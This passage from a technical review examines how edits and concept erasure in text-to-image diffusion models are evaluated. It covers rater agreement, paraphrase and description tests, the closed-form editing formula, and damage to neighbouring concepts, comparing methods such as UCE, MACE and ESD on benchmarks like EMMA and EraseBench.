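The choice of raters also affected the scores. Raters screened only for age and past approval by employers took a median of 12 seconds per task, agreed little with one another (α was about 0.1), and gave Stable Diffusion's images an average of 3.81 out of 5 for realism. Workers with the platform's "Masters" status took 25 seconds, agreed much better, and gave an average of 2.65. Hurried raters could therefore miss damage caused by an edit.

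Agreement also fell on difficult prompts. For realism, it was 0.41 on everyday captions and 0.13 on DrawBench, a set of deliberately hard prompts. For the match to the text, it was 0.48 and 0.19. Otani and colleagues suggest that people find it difficult to grade badly flawed pictures. Edited models often produce such pictures, so people who agree well on ordinary images may not agree well on images produced after an edit.

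Raters can also lack the knowledge to judge styles and characters. In *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*, Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026) asked six raters yes-or-no questions about artistic styles, landmarks and named characters or products. All six had postgraduate degrees in computer vision or machine learning, yet 63% of their answers were "unsure". With three reference images beside the picture, the share of "unsure" answers dropped to 2.5%. Agreement rose from 0.47 to 0.57, and to 0.64 when raters graded the similarity instead of answering yes or no. The confidence intervals for these three agreement values overlap, so it is much clearer that reference images reduce "unsure" answers than that they improve agreement.

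Eldesokey and colleagues compared a 1-to-5 score for visible flaws with a brush that raters used to mark the faulty areas. With the score, raters differed by two points or more on 62.2% of images, and agreement between raters (α) was 0.39. With the brush, α was 0.82 and no image had a comparably large difference. The higher α is better evidence that the brush helps than the lack of large differences, because a difference had to reach 40% of the image's area to count as large, and raters in a later test marked less than 1% on average.

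A coarser scale can raise agreement a little. In *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), merging the top two grades and the bottom two raised agreement (kappa) from 0.58 to 0.62 on one prompt set and from 0.33 to 0.41 on another, and left it almost unchanged on the third. *EvalMuse-40K* (2024) instead increases the number of ratings from three to six for images whose scores differ by two points or more.

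More raters cannot make up for too few prompts. When Otani and colleagues repeatedly drew small samples from 1,000 captions, the ranking of four image generators often changed by chance. They say in one part of their paper that a stable ranking needs more than 100 prompts and in another that it needs more than 500, both far more than the 11 used for LocoGen.

Even noisy ratings can expose errors in automatic scores once there are enough of them. Otani and colleagues collected three ratings for each of 5,000 images:

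| Images | Match to text, people | CLIP score | Realism, people | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAFITE | 3.73 | 0.82 | 1.77 | 34.46 |
| GLIDE | 2.96 | 0.68 | 2.56 | 39.80 |
| CogView2 | 3.55 | 0.68 | 2.19 | 29.57 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 4.35 | 0.78 | 3.09 | 32.19 |
| Real photographs | 4.78 | 0.76 | 4.49 | – |

LAFITE's images got higher CLIP scores than real photographs, but people rated their match to the text a point lower than that of the photographs. LAFITE was trained with CLIP as part of its objective, so this is an example of the bias that might favour ReFACT. CogView2 had the best FID, but people ranked it third of the four generators for realism.

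### What a sound study needs

Raters should see unlabelled images in random order, so that they cannot tell which model produced each one. Some pairs should be controls in which the target concept has not changed. For an edited model, a control can be two images from the original model with different seeds. A prompt swap needs a different control, because the same seed and prompt produce identical images. The experimenter could give the located layers a reworded prompt, such as "a house as Van Gogh would paint it", which changes the image but should keep the style. If raters saw a loss of style in 40% of these control pairs, LocoGen's 90.28% for style would mean much less.

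Raters should answer separate questions about the target, the rest of the scene and visible flaws. If an edit removes Van Gogh's style, they should also judge images generated from prompts for Monet and other artists with similar styles, with real works shown beside each image for comparison. Studies should report the exact questions, the numbers of prompts, raters and ratings per image, the agreement for each question and the share of ratings at each point of the scale. Ratings for the same prompt tend to be similar, so confidence intervals should come from resampling whole prompts.

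Human ratings need not be expensive. Otani and colleagues paid five cents per task and collected 15,000 ratings in 30 hours, for a total of about $750 before fees. At that rate, it would cost about $100 for five raters to judge images from the original and edited models on 100 target prompts and 100 neighbouring ones. Adding reference images or extra questions would take raters more time, and they should be paid more for it.

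## Paraphrases, synonyms and indirect descriptions

Someone who wants a picture of a cat can type "a cat on a sofa", "a kitty", "a Siamese" or a sentence about a small whiskered animal that purrs. Each wording is further from the word "cat" than the one before. Tests of an edit follow the same order, starting with the edited wording in a new context, then a synonym, a subtype, a short description and a long description.

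The generality scores for TIMED and RoAD average over prompts at several of these distances. The green-dog entry, for example, includes both "An angry dog" and "A bulldog". In RoAD's entry for the Prince of Wales, only one of the five positives, "Heir apparent to the British throne", leaves out the title. If every entry followed this pattern, an edit that always worked on prompts with the title and never on prompts without it would still score 80%. ReFACT's 86.80% could then mean that it succeeded on only 34% of the prompts without the title.

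Arad and colleagues also show pictures in which ReFACT's edits extend to other words. After an edit made Beyoncé the prime minister of Canada, prompts with the abbreviation "PM" produced her too. An edit to "cat" carried over to "kitten", and an edit to "apple" carried over to "Granny Smith". These selected examples show that an edit can spread, but not how often it does. Whether an edit should spread is also more debatable when the words are less close in meaning. "PM" means the same as "Prime Minister", but a Granny Smith is a green variety of apple, and some users would want it to stay green after an edit that makes apples blue.

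### Paraphrases with and without the edited words

In CAKE, Gu and colleagues score new contexts and paraphrases separately. One group of prompts keeps the edited wording and adds a scene, as in "The president of the United States eating an apple". Another changes the wording as well, as in "The U.S. president eating strawberries". Using their threshold rule, they report these success rates on Stable Diffusion 1.4:

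| Method | Edit prompt | Same wording, new scene | Paraphrase, new scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited baseline | 0.00 | 3.09 | 3.10 |
| TIME, adapted | 3.50 | 12.68 | 10.37 |
| ReFACT | 33.70 | 42.46 | 34.10 |
| EMCID | 82.60 | 48.48 | 39.43 |
| MPE | 94.40 | 88.84 | 63.07 |

EMCID spreads each edit over several layers. MPE leaves the image model unchanged and uses GPT-3.5-turbo to replace the outdated part of each prompt.

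The last two columns are the easiest to compare because both kinds of prompt include a scene. With the baseline subtracted, ReFACT and EMCID kept about 80% of their effect when the wording changed, and MPE kept 70%. Paraphrases are therefore also a problem for MPE, which changes no weights, because its language model still has to match both phrases to the same person.

The first column is harder to compare with the others. When a prompt includes a scene, the target text does too, so a picture of anyone eating an apple partly matches "Tim Cook eating an apple". This may be why ReFACT seems to work better in new scenes than on the prompt used for the edit.

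### Descriptions that leave out the name

In *EMMA*, Wei and colleagues tested wordings further from the name, using 206 concepts in five domains: 79 everyday objects, 50 celebrities, 40 artists' styles, 30 logos and 7 kinds of harmful content. The explicit prompts contain the concept's name, either alone in a short template or run together with another word, as in "cutecat". For the implicit prompts, which avoid the name, ChatGPT wrote five short and five long descriptions of each concept. It also wrote ten synonyms or nicknames for each concept, except for celebrities and styles. One long description of a dog mentions a loyal, energetic companion that wags its tail and is eager for a walk.

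To check that the descriptions made sense, Wei and colleagues asked four native English speakers to match 94 of them, each to one of five concepts. They chose correctly for 91% of the short descriptions and 93% of the long ones. They matched every object description correctly, but only 80% of those for artists' styles. Picking from five options is easier than naming a concept unprompted, so some descriptions may fit their concept without bringing it to mind.

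For objects, the erasure scores were as follows. Each is the percentage of images in which *EMMA*'s classifier did not find the object:

| Prompt | Unedited model | ESD | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 5.7 | 89.7 | 82.6 | 98.6 |
| Name joined to another word | 23.9 | 91.0 | 86.8 | 97.8 |
| Synonym | 40.9 | 82.1 | 80.1 | 90.5 |
| Short description | 29.3 | 67.6 | 78.0 | 76.4 |
| Long description | 23.2 | 61.7 | 73.8 | 70.5 |

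In *EMMA*, MACE's score fell from 98.6% when prompts named the object to 70.5% when they described it at length. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) also notes that prompts with related meanings but different words can bring erased concepts back.

### Correcting for what the unedited model draws

These scores need correcting for the unedited model's own failures, which are most common with synonyms. Let $a$ be the percentage of the unedited model's images that contain the concept, and $b$ the percentage after the edit. The share of appearances that the edit removed is

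$$r = \frac{a-b}{a}.$$

For MACE and long descriptions of objects, $a = 100 - 23.2 = 76.8$ and $b = 100 - 70.5 = 29.5$, so

$$r = \frac{76.8-29.5}{76.8} = 0.62.$$

The same calculation for the other prompts gives these percentages:

| Prompt | ESD | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 89 | 82 | 99 |
| Name joined to another word | 88 | 83 | 97 |
| Synonym | 70 | 66 | 84 |
| Short description | 54 | 69 | 67 |
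| Long description | 50 | 66 | 62 |

The correction matters most for synonyms. UCE's raw score fell by only 2.5 points between names and synonyms, but the share it removed fell from 82% to 66%, as low as for long descriptions. Concept Ablation removed nothing on synonyms, where it scored 40.6% and the unedited model scored 40.9%. Because it scored only 16.5% on names, the raw scores alone would suggest that it worked better on words further from the edit.

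The correction also changes the comparison between domains. For MACE, the results are:

| Domain | Before, long descriptions | After, long descriptions | Raw erasure score | Share removed, long descriptions | Share removed, names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 76.8 | 29.5 | 70.5 | 62 | 99 |
| Celebrities | 7.5 | 2.4 | 97.6 | 68 | 97 |
| Artists' styles | 10.9 | 6.9 | 93.1 | 37 | 95 |
| Logos | 15.8 | 10.5 | 89.5 | 34 | 76 |
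| Harmful content | 39.4 | 34.5 | 65.5 | 12 | 65 |

MACE removed a smaller share of described styles than of described objects. Its raw erasure score was still much higher for styles, because the unedited model rarely produced a recognizable style from a description.

The raw score of 97.6% for celebrities likewise shows little, because the unedited model already scored 92.5%. The corrected share of 68% is also uncertain, because it depends on a drop from 7.5% to 2.4% in how often the classifier found the celebrity. If the classifier wrongly found the celebrity in 1% of the images without that person, the share removed would be about 78%. The same error rate would leave the result for objects at 62%. The few successful celebrity images may also come from a handful of people with unusually telling descriptions, which the average does not reveal.

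All these shares are net figures, and they are too high if the classifier misses partly removed concepts more often than intact ones. Screening the prompts beforehand, as in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, would make the correction nearly unnecessary, but it would probably exclude almost all of *EMMA*'s celebrity descriptions.

### A second test with a different order

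The ranking of methods depends on how far the prompts are from the name. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Surgery*, tested ten kinds of object with simple named prompts and with paraphrases from ChatGPT. For an airplane, one paraphrase was "A sleek jetliner soaring through clear skies". The first two columns below give the percentage of images in which a detector found the object:

| Model | Named | Paraphrased | Share removed, paraphrases |
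|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.1 | 87.2 | – |
| ESD-x | 22.2 | 63.2 | 28 |
| Concept Ablation | 3.3 | 47.6 | 45 |
| UCE | 2.3 | 28.2 | 68 |
| MACE | 0.4 | 13.8 | 84 |

MACE clearly beat UCE on these paraphrases, while UCE was slightly ahead on *EMMA*'s long descriptions. A jetliner is a kind of airplane, so if the other paraphrases are like this one, they are closer to *EMMA*'s synonyms than to its descriptions. MACE removed 84% and UCE 66% on those synonyms, almost the same as on these paraphrases.

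The close match may be partly luck, because the two tests gave very different results for Concept Ablation. It removed 97% of named objects in this test and 11% in *EMMA*, so the set-ups must differ in some important way. Results also varied between objects. With UCE, the paraphrases still produced a bird in 62% of images but a cat in only 6%.

Xiong and colleagues' method left the object in 2.0% of images generated from paraphrases. It uses the embedding of the whole prompt to estimate whether the concept is present, then subtracts the concept's direction from that embedding. For objects, it also runs a detector on the finished image and repeats the process with a stronger correction if the object is still there. Part of its advantage may therefore come from this image check, which the other methods lack.

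### Why an edit reaches some words and misses others

The closed-form edit offers a simple explanation for the effect of distance. Suppose the edit covers a single token with embedding $c$ and desired output $v^*$. The formula for the new matrix then reduces to

$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wc)\,c^\top}{\lambda + \lVert c \rVert^2},$$

and the output for any other token, with embedding $x$, changes by

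$$W'x - Wx = \frac{c^\top x}{\lambda + \lVert c \rVert^2}\,(v^* - Wc).$$

The edit determines the direction of the change. Its size depends on the dot product $c^\top x$, which is large when the two embeddings have similar directions and lengths. An edit to "cat" should therefore affect "kitten" strongly if the text encoder gives the two words similar embeddings, and affect "whiskers" less. In a long description, the later tokens also carry information from the earlier ones, so some of their embeddings may be fairly close to that of "cat" even though the word never appears. This could be one reason edits remove many described objects even though the descriptions weren't used to make the edits.

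UCE and MACE add further terms or training, so the formula describes only the simplest case. It does show why an edit that affects more synonyms can also change neighbouring concepts. The embedding of "lynx", for example, may also be similar to that of "cat", and the dot product alone does not distinguish the similar words the user wanted to change from the rest.

### Removing a name or removing a concept

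Wei and colleagues conclude that current methods remove concepts only superficially. They argue that these methods mostly break the link between a word and a concept, and that future methods should instead change how the model represents the concept. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* makes a related distinction between guidance-based avoidance and destruction-based removal. Guidance-based avoidance steers the model away from a concept when a prompt mentions it, but may leave the knowledge needed to draw it. Destruction-based removal makes the model unlikely to draw the concept whatever the input.

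Indirect descriptions can provide evidence that an edited model is avoiding a concept rather than unable to draw it. If the model draws a dog from a sentence about a loyal companion that wants a walk, the edit has not removed its ability to draw dogs. A picture without a dog is weaker evidence that the ability is gone, because the prompt may simply not have triggered it. This is true even if the picture is coherent, since an unedited model usually draws a coherent picture from a meaningless string of letters. Inputs found by deliberate search can also bring back concepts that ordinary prompts no longer produce.

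Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, warn that a concept's absence from the images does not prove that the model has lost it, and that its return may depend on information supplied by the test. The second warning also applies to detailed descriptions. One of *EMMA*'s prompts for the Converse logo mentions black canvas high-top shoes and a star in a circle. A model that had lost the logo but could still draw shoes, stars and circles might produce something close to the logo. The description of the dog gives much less visual detail, so a dog in that picture is better evidence that the model has kept the concept. Longer descriptions are therefore not always stricter tests, because they may also supply more of the visual details the model needs.

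A prompt can fail to reveal a successful edit, just as it can fail to reveal a surviving concept. In a second test on UniKE, Gao and colleagues had the edited models write the relevant fact before generating the image. Adding this text to the prompt raised image accuracy for every combination of model and editing method, by up to 18.6 percentage points. In those cases, the model had the new fact but had not used it when given only the image prompt.

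### When a description should count as the target

Whether an edit should affect a description depends on how the evaluator defines the edit's target. Gu and colleagues define it by meaning, so every paraphrase of the edit prompt should give the new result, and every other prompt should give the same image as before. What counts as a paraphrase is unclear under this definition. For example, "heir apparent to the British throne" usually refers to the Prince of Wales, but Charles was heir apparent for about six years before he received the title, so an edit to the holder of the title need not change the heir.

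*TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) counts a prompt as part of the target if it makes the original model produce the concept. This definition would include most of *EMMA*'s descriptions of objects and exclude most of its descriptions of celebrities. It also includes prompts that do not refer to the concept. If "a cosy living room" usually produces a cat, it is a target prompt for an edit that erases cats. Some prompts produce the concept only some of the time, so an evaluator would have to set a cutoff.

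Neither definition suits every purpose. After an edit that changes the default colour of roses to blue, a prompt describing a thorny flower with red petals should still produce a red flower, because the user asked for that colour. Under *TEA*'s definition, this prompt would be part of the target if the original model drew a red rose from it. For an artist who wants a model to stop imitating their work when users request it, the name may matter most. A description such as "thick paint and bright complementary colours" can fit several painters, and blocking all such descriptions would also affect users with no interest in that artist.

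For harmful content, the aim is usually to prevent the image however the request is worded, so an image produced from an indirect description counts as a failure. MACE removed 65% of the harmful images when prompts named the category but only 12% when long descriptions replaced the name. Wei and colleagues told ChatGPT to keep these descriptions indirect and safe, so some of the images the classifiers flagged may have been mild or harmless. People would need to review the flagged images to determine how much serious content MACE missed.

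## Effects on neighbouring concepts

An edit to "cat" spreads to "kitten" because their embeddings overlap. For the same reason, it can also spread to "lynx", which it should leave unchanged. A short calculation shows how large this effect is for the closed-form edit and why the penalty $\lambda$ cannot prevent it.

### Why an edit spreads

For an edit with a single source token $c$, let $r = v^* - Wc$ be the change that the edit requests in the output for that token. As with the synonyms of "cat", the output for a neighbouring concept with embedding $n$ shifts by

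$$(W'-W)\,n = \frac{c\cdot n}{\lambda+\lVert c\rVert^2}\;r .$$

The neighbour moves in the same direction as the source, only less far. Suppose both embeddings have length 1 and $c\cdot n = 0.8$. They then receive these shares of the requested change:

| Concept | $\lambda = 0.1$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Neighbour | 0.73 | 0.40 |

Raising $\lambda$ weakens the edit and the side effect by the same factor, so it doesn't make the edit more selective. The neighbour gets 80% of the source's shift at any $\lambda$, because $\lambda$ cancels out of the ratio of the two shifts.

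Real embeddings are much longer than 1. In the example, raising $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 10 would reduce the source's share from 0.99 to 0.09. When Orgad and colleagues raised $\lambda$ over the same range on their tuning list, TIME's generality stayed between 65% and 68%. It fell to 57.0% at $\lambda = 1{,}000$ and 49.3% at 10,000, which suggests squared lengths in the hundreds or more. The effect of $\lambda$ depends on its size relative to $\lVert c\rVert^2$, so a value that works with one text encoder may be far too weak or too strong with another.

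The shares also describe keys and values rather than images. The softmax and the later layers are nonlinear, so a lynx whose values have shifted 40% of the way might look the same as before, or it might disappear. Determining the visible effect requires generating images.

### Protecting a list of neighbours

An editor can tell the formula which concepts to leave alone. Let $p_j$ be the embeddings of those concepts. Adding the term $\sum_j \lVert W'p_j - Wp_j\rVert^2$ to the objective penalizes any change in their outputs, and the solution becomes

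$$W' = \Big(\lambda W + \sum_i v_i^* c_i^\top + \sum_j W p_j p_j^\top\Big)\Big(\lambda I + \sum_i c_i c_i^\top + \sum_j p_j p_j^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) follows this principle. Amara and colleagues describe it as working with one set of concepts to edit and another to preserve. Some words already get this protection in TIME by accident. The words "a pack of" come before "blue" in "a pack of blue roses", so the left-to-right encoder gives them the same embeddings as in "a pack of roses", and their requested change is zero.

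Suppose that an editor changes "cat", protects "lynx" and leaves "tabby" off both lists, and that all three embeddings have length 1 and a dot product of 0.8 with one another. The shares of the requested change are then:

| Concept | $\lambda = 0.1$, no list | $\lambda = 0.1$, lynx protected | $\lambda = 1$, no list | $\lambda = 1$, lynx protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
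| Lynx | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Tabby | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

The list separates the lynx from the cat, which $\lambda$ alone could not do. A small $\lambda$ now helps because it lets the matrix change enough to separate them. But the list also protects the tabby, whose share falls from 0.73 to 0.42. This is a loss of generality if tabbies were meant to change along with cats. If the third concept were a panther instead, a share of 0.42 would mean that a neighbour missing from the list was only partly protected.

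Amara and colleagues saw the same trade-off in example images. They erased "cat" while adding concepts such as "tiger" and "panther" to the retain set, the list of concepts that an erasure method tries to preserve. This improved the images of related animals, though not to their original quality. Adding "house", "elephant" and "boat" instead did not prevent the flaws in those images. As they added more of the cat's close relatives, cats began to reappear.

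### The choice of replacement

The shift also depends on $r$, the difference between the desired output and the old one. A replacement further from the target makes $r$ longer, which moves every neighbour further. Erasing "cat" by turning it into "dog" should therefore damage neighbouring concepts less than turning it into "sky".

*SELECT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varied only the replacement concept for ten target concepts, keeping the erasure algorithm and its settings fixed. Replacements unrelated to the target removed it strongly but damaged its neighbours most. Replacements that overlapped with the target did less damage but removed it least. Siblings with mutually exclusive attributes, which are concepts in the target's category that lack what defines it, gave the best balance.

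SELECT replaces the target with a sibling concept and adds other siblings to the list of concepts to preserve. Combined with the eraser *SPEED* on nine targets, it reduced the share of images in which CLIP recognized the target to 0.5%, compared with 35.6% when the replacement was a general word such as "sky" or "ground". Recognition of neighbours was almost the same, at 92.5% compared with 91.6%. Because SELECT changes both the replacement and the list, this result doesn't show how much each contributes. A language model also suggested both the siblings to protect and the neighbours for testing. If the two lists overlap, part of the score comes from concepts that the edit was explicitly set to preserve, so evaluators should test on neighbours that the editor did not protect.

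Amara and colleagues used an empty text as the replacement for every method that needed one, and kept each method's default retain set. Their results therefore describe the methods in that configuration, and a closer replacement or a better retain set might have spared more neighbouring concepts.

### Ways of choosing neighbours to test

Orgad and colleagues compiled the list of negatives in TIMED. People who compile such a list can choose close and sensible cases, but their choices are hard to reproduce, and an easy list makes an edit look more specific than it is.

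Wei and colleagues asked ChatGPT for the five concepts most similar to each target within the same domain. Their judge for objects recognizes only the everyday categories of MS-COCO, which limits how similar the neighbours can be. After an edit to "cat", they can test a dog but not a lynx. None of the other 78 categories is very similar to a fire hydrant.

Amara and colleagues built their benchmark, EraseBench, by combining suggestions from language models with the category tree of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. People then checked the list and removed concepts that existing models could not draw well. The benchmark groups neighbours by their relation to the target. It lists tiger, cheetah, lynx and panther as objects visually similar to a cat, and Cézanne and Bernard as artists similar in style to Van Gogh. A lock and a key are a "binomial", a pair often mentioned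 together. A fourth group is named after subsets and supersets, although many of its pairs, such as lemon and lime or latte and cappuccino, are siblings. Automatic suggestions still need careful checking, as the published list gives "violin" as a neighbour of "emerald", probably a copying error.

A hierarchy makes the choice systematic. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha et al., 2025) introduces SEE (Side Effect Evaluation), which uses 79 MS-COCO objects in 11 broader classes, such as vehicles and furniture. Each object is combined with up to three attributes (size, colour and material), giving 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in all. The erase set contains the target concept and everything below it in the hierarchy, so for "car" it includes "red car" and "small red wooden car". All other prompts belong to the preserve set.

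SEE also measures the distance between each prompt and the target, as the cosine between their CLIP text embeddings and as the number of attributes that differ. This lets an evaluator plot damage against distance instead of sorting prompts into "similar" and "unrelated". However, a tree groups things by category, which isn't always how a model relates them. A bus and a boat are siblings as vehicles, but a bus looks more like a train.

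### How much more close concepts lose

The results for objects in *EMMA* show the effect of distance most directly, because the same judge scored both randomly chosen and similar concepts. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Target erased, by name | Random concepts retained | Similar concepts retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 5.7 | 94.4 | 94.5 |
| Concept Ablation | 16.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
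| ESD | 89.7 | 87.8 | 74.6 |
| UCE | 82.6 | 93.4 | 86.0 |
| MACE | 98.6 | 91.6 | 79.4 |

MACE lowers scores by about three points on random concepts but by 15 on similar ones, so testing only random concepts would understate its side effects. Concept Ablation has the best retention, but it hardly erased anything, so its scores are not evidence that it can remove a target without damaging neighbouring concepts.

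In other domains, the unedited model does not always draw random and similar concepts equally well, so the comparison has to allow for its scores. The next table gives the loss on similar concepts minus the loss on random ones, both measured from the unedited model, in percentage points:

| Domain | ESD | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 13.3 | 7.5 | 12.3 |
| Celebrities | 13.0 | 8.7 | 3.9 |
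| Artists' styles | 12.5 | 10.7 | 5.5 |
| Logos | −0.3 | 0.7 | −2.1 |

For celebrities, whose unedited retention score was suspiciously low, the subtraction also removes any error that affects both groups equally. The extra loss for logos is close to zero. Wei and colleagues describe MACE's drop from 36.9% for random logos to 34.7% for similar ones as small, but the unedited model's score drops further, from 43.5% to 39.2%. These figures are therefore no evidence that MACE harmed similar logos more than random ones.

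A small extra loss can also mean that the random concepts were already close to the target. ESD lost 36 points on randomly chosen styles and 49 on similar ones. Any two painting styles have a good deal in common, so a randomly chosen style is also a neighbour to some degree.

Saha and colleagues found that damage to neighbouring concepts grew with their similarity to the target for all six methods they tested on SEE. This fits the formula, although several of the methods use training rather than a closed-form edit. For example, erasing "cup" reduced the share of images in which CLIP recognized a wine glass from 91% to between 41% and 47%. Prompts in the erase set that were further from the target, such as those with several attributes, also produced the erased concept more often.

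SEE's averages are much worse than those for random objects in *EMMA*, even though most of SEE's preserve set has little to do with any one target. In SEE, UCE retained 67% of the preserve set and the other five methods between 53% and 58%, while the unedited model scored 92%. In *EMMA*, UCE lost only one point on random objects drawn from the same 79 categories. The choice of judge is unlikely to explain the difference, because three question-answering models gave SEE scores within three points of CLIP's.

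The attributes may explain part of the gap. In an example from Saha and colleagues, none of the methods left the model able to draw a blue chair after erasing "blue couch". An edit to a phrase containing "blue" can spread to every other prompt with that word, and nearly all prompts in SEE use the same nine attribute words. If the averages include many targets with attribute words, they measure spread through shared adjectives as well as between objects. The two averages are not comparable until someone runs both kinds of prompt on the same edited models.

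### What an average can hide

For EraseBench, Amara and colleagues wrote more than ten prompts per concept with the help of a language model, generated ten images for each and used CLIP to classify them. They call the share of correctly classified neighbours "sensitivity" (higher is better). The table shows how often CLIP still recognized the target and how often it recognized the neighbours, in per cent. RECELER and AdvUnlearn train against prompts designed to bring the erased concept back.

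| Model | Target object | Similar objects | Target artist | Similar artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 86.5 | 85.0 | 72.3 | 69.0 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 82.7 | 21.1 | 61.0 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 65.9 | 15.1 | 40.3 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 66.4 | 20.2 | 49.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 64.3 | 14.5 | 27.4 |
| RECELER | 8.1 | 65.4 | 8.7 | 22.8 |

UCE preserved the neighbours best but left the target object in 42% of images. A stronger setting might have removed more of the target but also damaged the neighbours more, so these figures do not show that UCE is the more precise method. MACE and ESD are easier to compare on objects because they retained similar shares of the neighbours. Of the two, MACE removed more of the target. To rank the methods fairly, evaluators would need to vary each method's strength and compare retention at the same level of erasure.

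Amara and colleagues also report a combined score, the harmonic mean of target removal, paraphrase removal and neighbour retention, which makes damage to neighbouring concepts less visible. On objects, RECELER scores highest at 77.6, compared with 49.3 for UCE, although RECELER lost about 20 points on neighbours and UCE lost two. RECELER ranks higher because two of the three measures reward removal. Someone who cares more about side effects could reasonably prefer UCE.

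The results for single concepts vary widely. After an edit to "cat", CLIP recognized these animals and unrelated things in the following percentages of images:

| Model | Tiger | Lynx | Panther | House | Hot air balloon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 100 | 94 | 84 | 100 | 100 |
| UCE | 90 | 69 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| ESD | 94 | 75 | 42 | 100 | 100 |
| MACE | 86 | 69 | 45 | 100 | 100 |
| AdvUnlearn | 99 | 74 | 77 | 100 | 100 |
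| RECELER | 27 | 12 | 15 | 100 | 100 |

A test with houses and balloons alone would have found no side effects in any method, including RECELER, which had nearly stopped drawing lynxes.

Despite its good average, UCE also fails severely on some neighbours. After it erased "goat", recognition of sheep fell from 99% to 37%, while recognition of bighorn sheep stayed at 96%. Over the six published neighbours of "cat" and "goat", the average is 87% for the unedited model, 67% for UCE and 75% for AdvUnlearn. AdvUnlearn leads by eight points on these two targets, although UCE leads by 18 points over all ten targets. An evaluation that used a question-answering judge on only four targets, including these two, also put AdvUnlearn slightly ahead on visually similar objects (83.1% against 80.3%). A study with only a few targets can rank the methods wrongly even if it generates many images for each target.

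Close neighbours are also hard for the judge to tell apart. After attempts to erase "seal" with ESD, UCE or MACE, CLIP recognized a seal in 67% to 74% of images, up from 53%. Erasure is unlikely to have made the model better at drawing seals. CLIP may have confused seals with sea lions in the original images, and the edits may have changed which label it chose. Measuring retention for concepts this similar requires a judge tested on that exact pair.

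Neighbouring concepts can look different from each other. Erasing "lock" reduced recognition of keys from 98% to 83% with UCE, 50% with MACE and 30% with RECELER. A key looks little like a lock, but the two words often appear together, which may bring their text embeddings closer. A list of neighbours based only on appearance would miss such cases.

### Similar shapes and settings

Some things resemble each other in pictures although their names have little in common. A person holds a camera in roughly the way they might hold a gun, and a dolphin has the general outline of a fish. *Beyond Text Prompts* introduced a metric for such cases in 2026, called Morpho-Contextual Concept Preservation (MCP). It scores how well an edited model still draws concepts that differ from the target in meaning but share its shape or setting. The published scores cover three neighbours each of "gun" and "tench",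 a freshwater fish:

| Erased concept | Neighbour | Unedited | ESD | UCE | Co-Erasing | TICoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun | Phone | 98.0 | 79.6 | 93.9 | 53.1 | 95.9 |
| Gun | Camera | 92.5 | 68.3 | 87.3 | 39.7 | 92.1 |
| Gun | Umbrella | 96.3 | 92.6 | 94.4 | 55.6 | 96.3 |
| Tench | Dolphin | 100.0 | 94.5 | 90.9 | 87.3 | 98.2 |
| Tench | Whale | 97.8 | 75.6 | 75.6 | 60.0 | 95.5 |
| Tench | Goldfish | 98.2 | 75.9 | 59.6 | 48.2 | 96.3 |

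Co-Erasing and TICoE both use reference pictures of the target as well as text. A picture of a gun also shows a hand, a grip and a pose, and an eraser that learns from it may suppress those too. That would explain why Co-Erasing lost more than half of the cameras. TICoE, which *Beyond Text Prompts* proposes, analyses the pictures at several scales to separate the object from its surroundings.

UCE works from text alone, and it affects concepts with related meanings more than concepts that look similar. It lost 39 points on goldfish, a close relative of the tench, but only five on cameras. ESD also works from text but lost 24 points on cameras, so working from text is not enough to protect concepts that look alike.

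General measures detect almost none of this damage. Co-Erasing and TICoE both have a CLIP score of 0.304 on everyday captions, although one retained 40% of the cameras and the other 92%.

The metric is new, and its published evidence is limited. The team that designed it also built the method that scores best on it, and the tests cover only six neighbours of two targets, with a small number of images. The phone scores for the unedited model, TICoE and UCE are consistent with 48, 47 and 46 successes out of 49, so TICoE and UCE may differ by only one image. Co-Erasing's losses are too large to be due to chance, but many of the smaller differences could be.

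### Where a neighbour ends

Spread is sometimes desirable, as when Orgad and colleagues used TIME to reduce gender stereotypes in 35 professions. For each profession, they edited a phrase such as "A CEO" towards "A female CEO" and searched for the $\lambda$ that gave about equal numbers of women and men. They then measured bias on other prompts as the average distance from an equal split, where 0 is an equal split and 1 means that every picture shows the same gender. Editing each profession separately reduced this average from 0.57 to 0.28.

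Each edit also changed other professions, most strongly those with the same stereotypical gender. When Orgad and colleagues edited "software developer" to produce more women, the model also generated more female CEOs. An edit to "physician" also affected neurologists and surgeons. The change to neurologists follows from the request, since they are physicians. Someone who wants less stereotyped pictures may also welcome the change to CEOs, even though CEOs are not developers. Orgad and colleagues call it debatable whether this effect is desirable.

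The spread makes the result harder to control. When they edited all the professions at once, bias fell only to 0.48, and they attribute the difficulty to the edits affecting one another. The joint edit also used a single $\lambda$ for every profession, while the separate edits used values from 0.01 for housekeepers to 1,000,000 for clerks. Some of the difference may therefore come from using a single $\lambda$.

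Prompts that named a gender mostly still produced it after editing. After edits towards men, prompts such as "a female nurse" gave women in 99.7% of images, compared with 100% before. After edits towards women, prompts that specified men gave men in 88.4% of images, down from 94%. Few users would consider it legitimate for an edit to override an explicit request, so such prompts make good negatives whatever the purpose of the edit.

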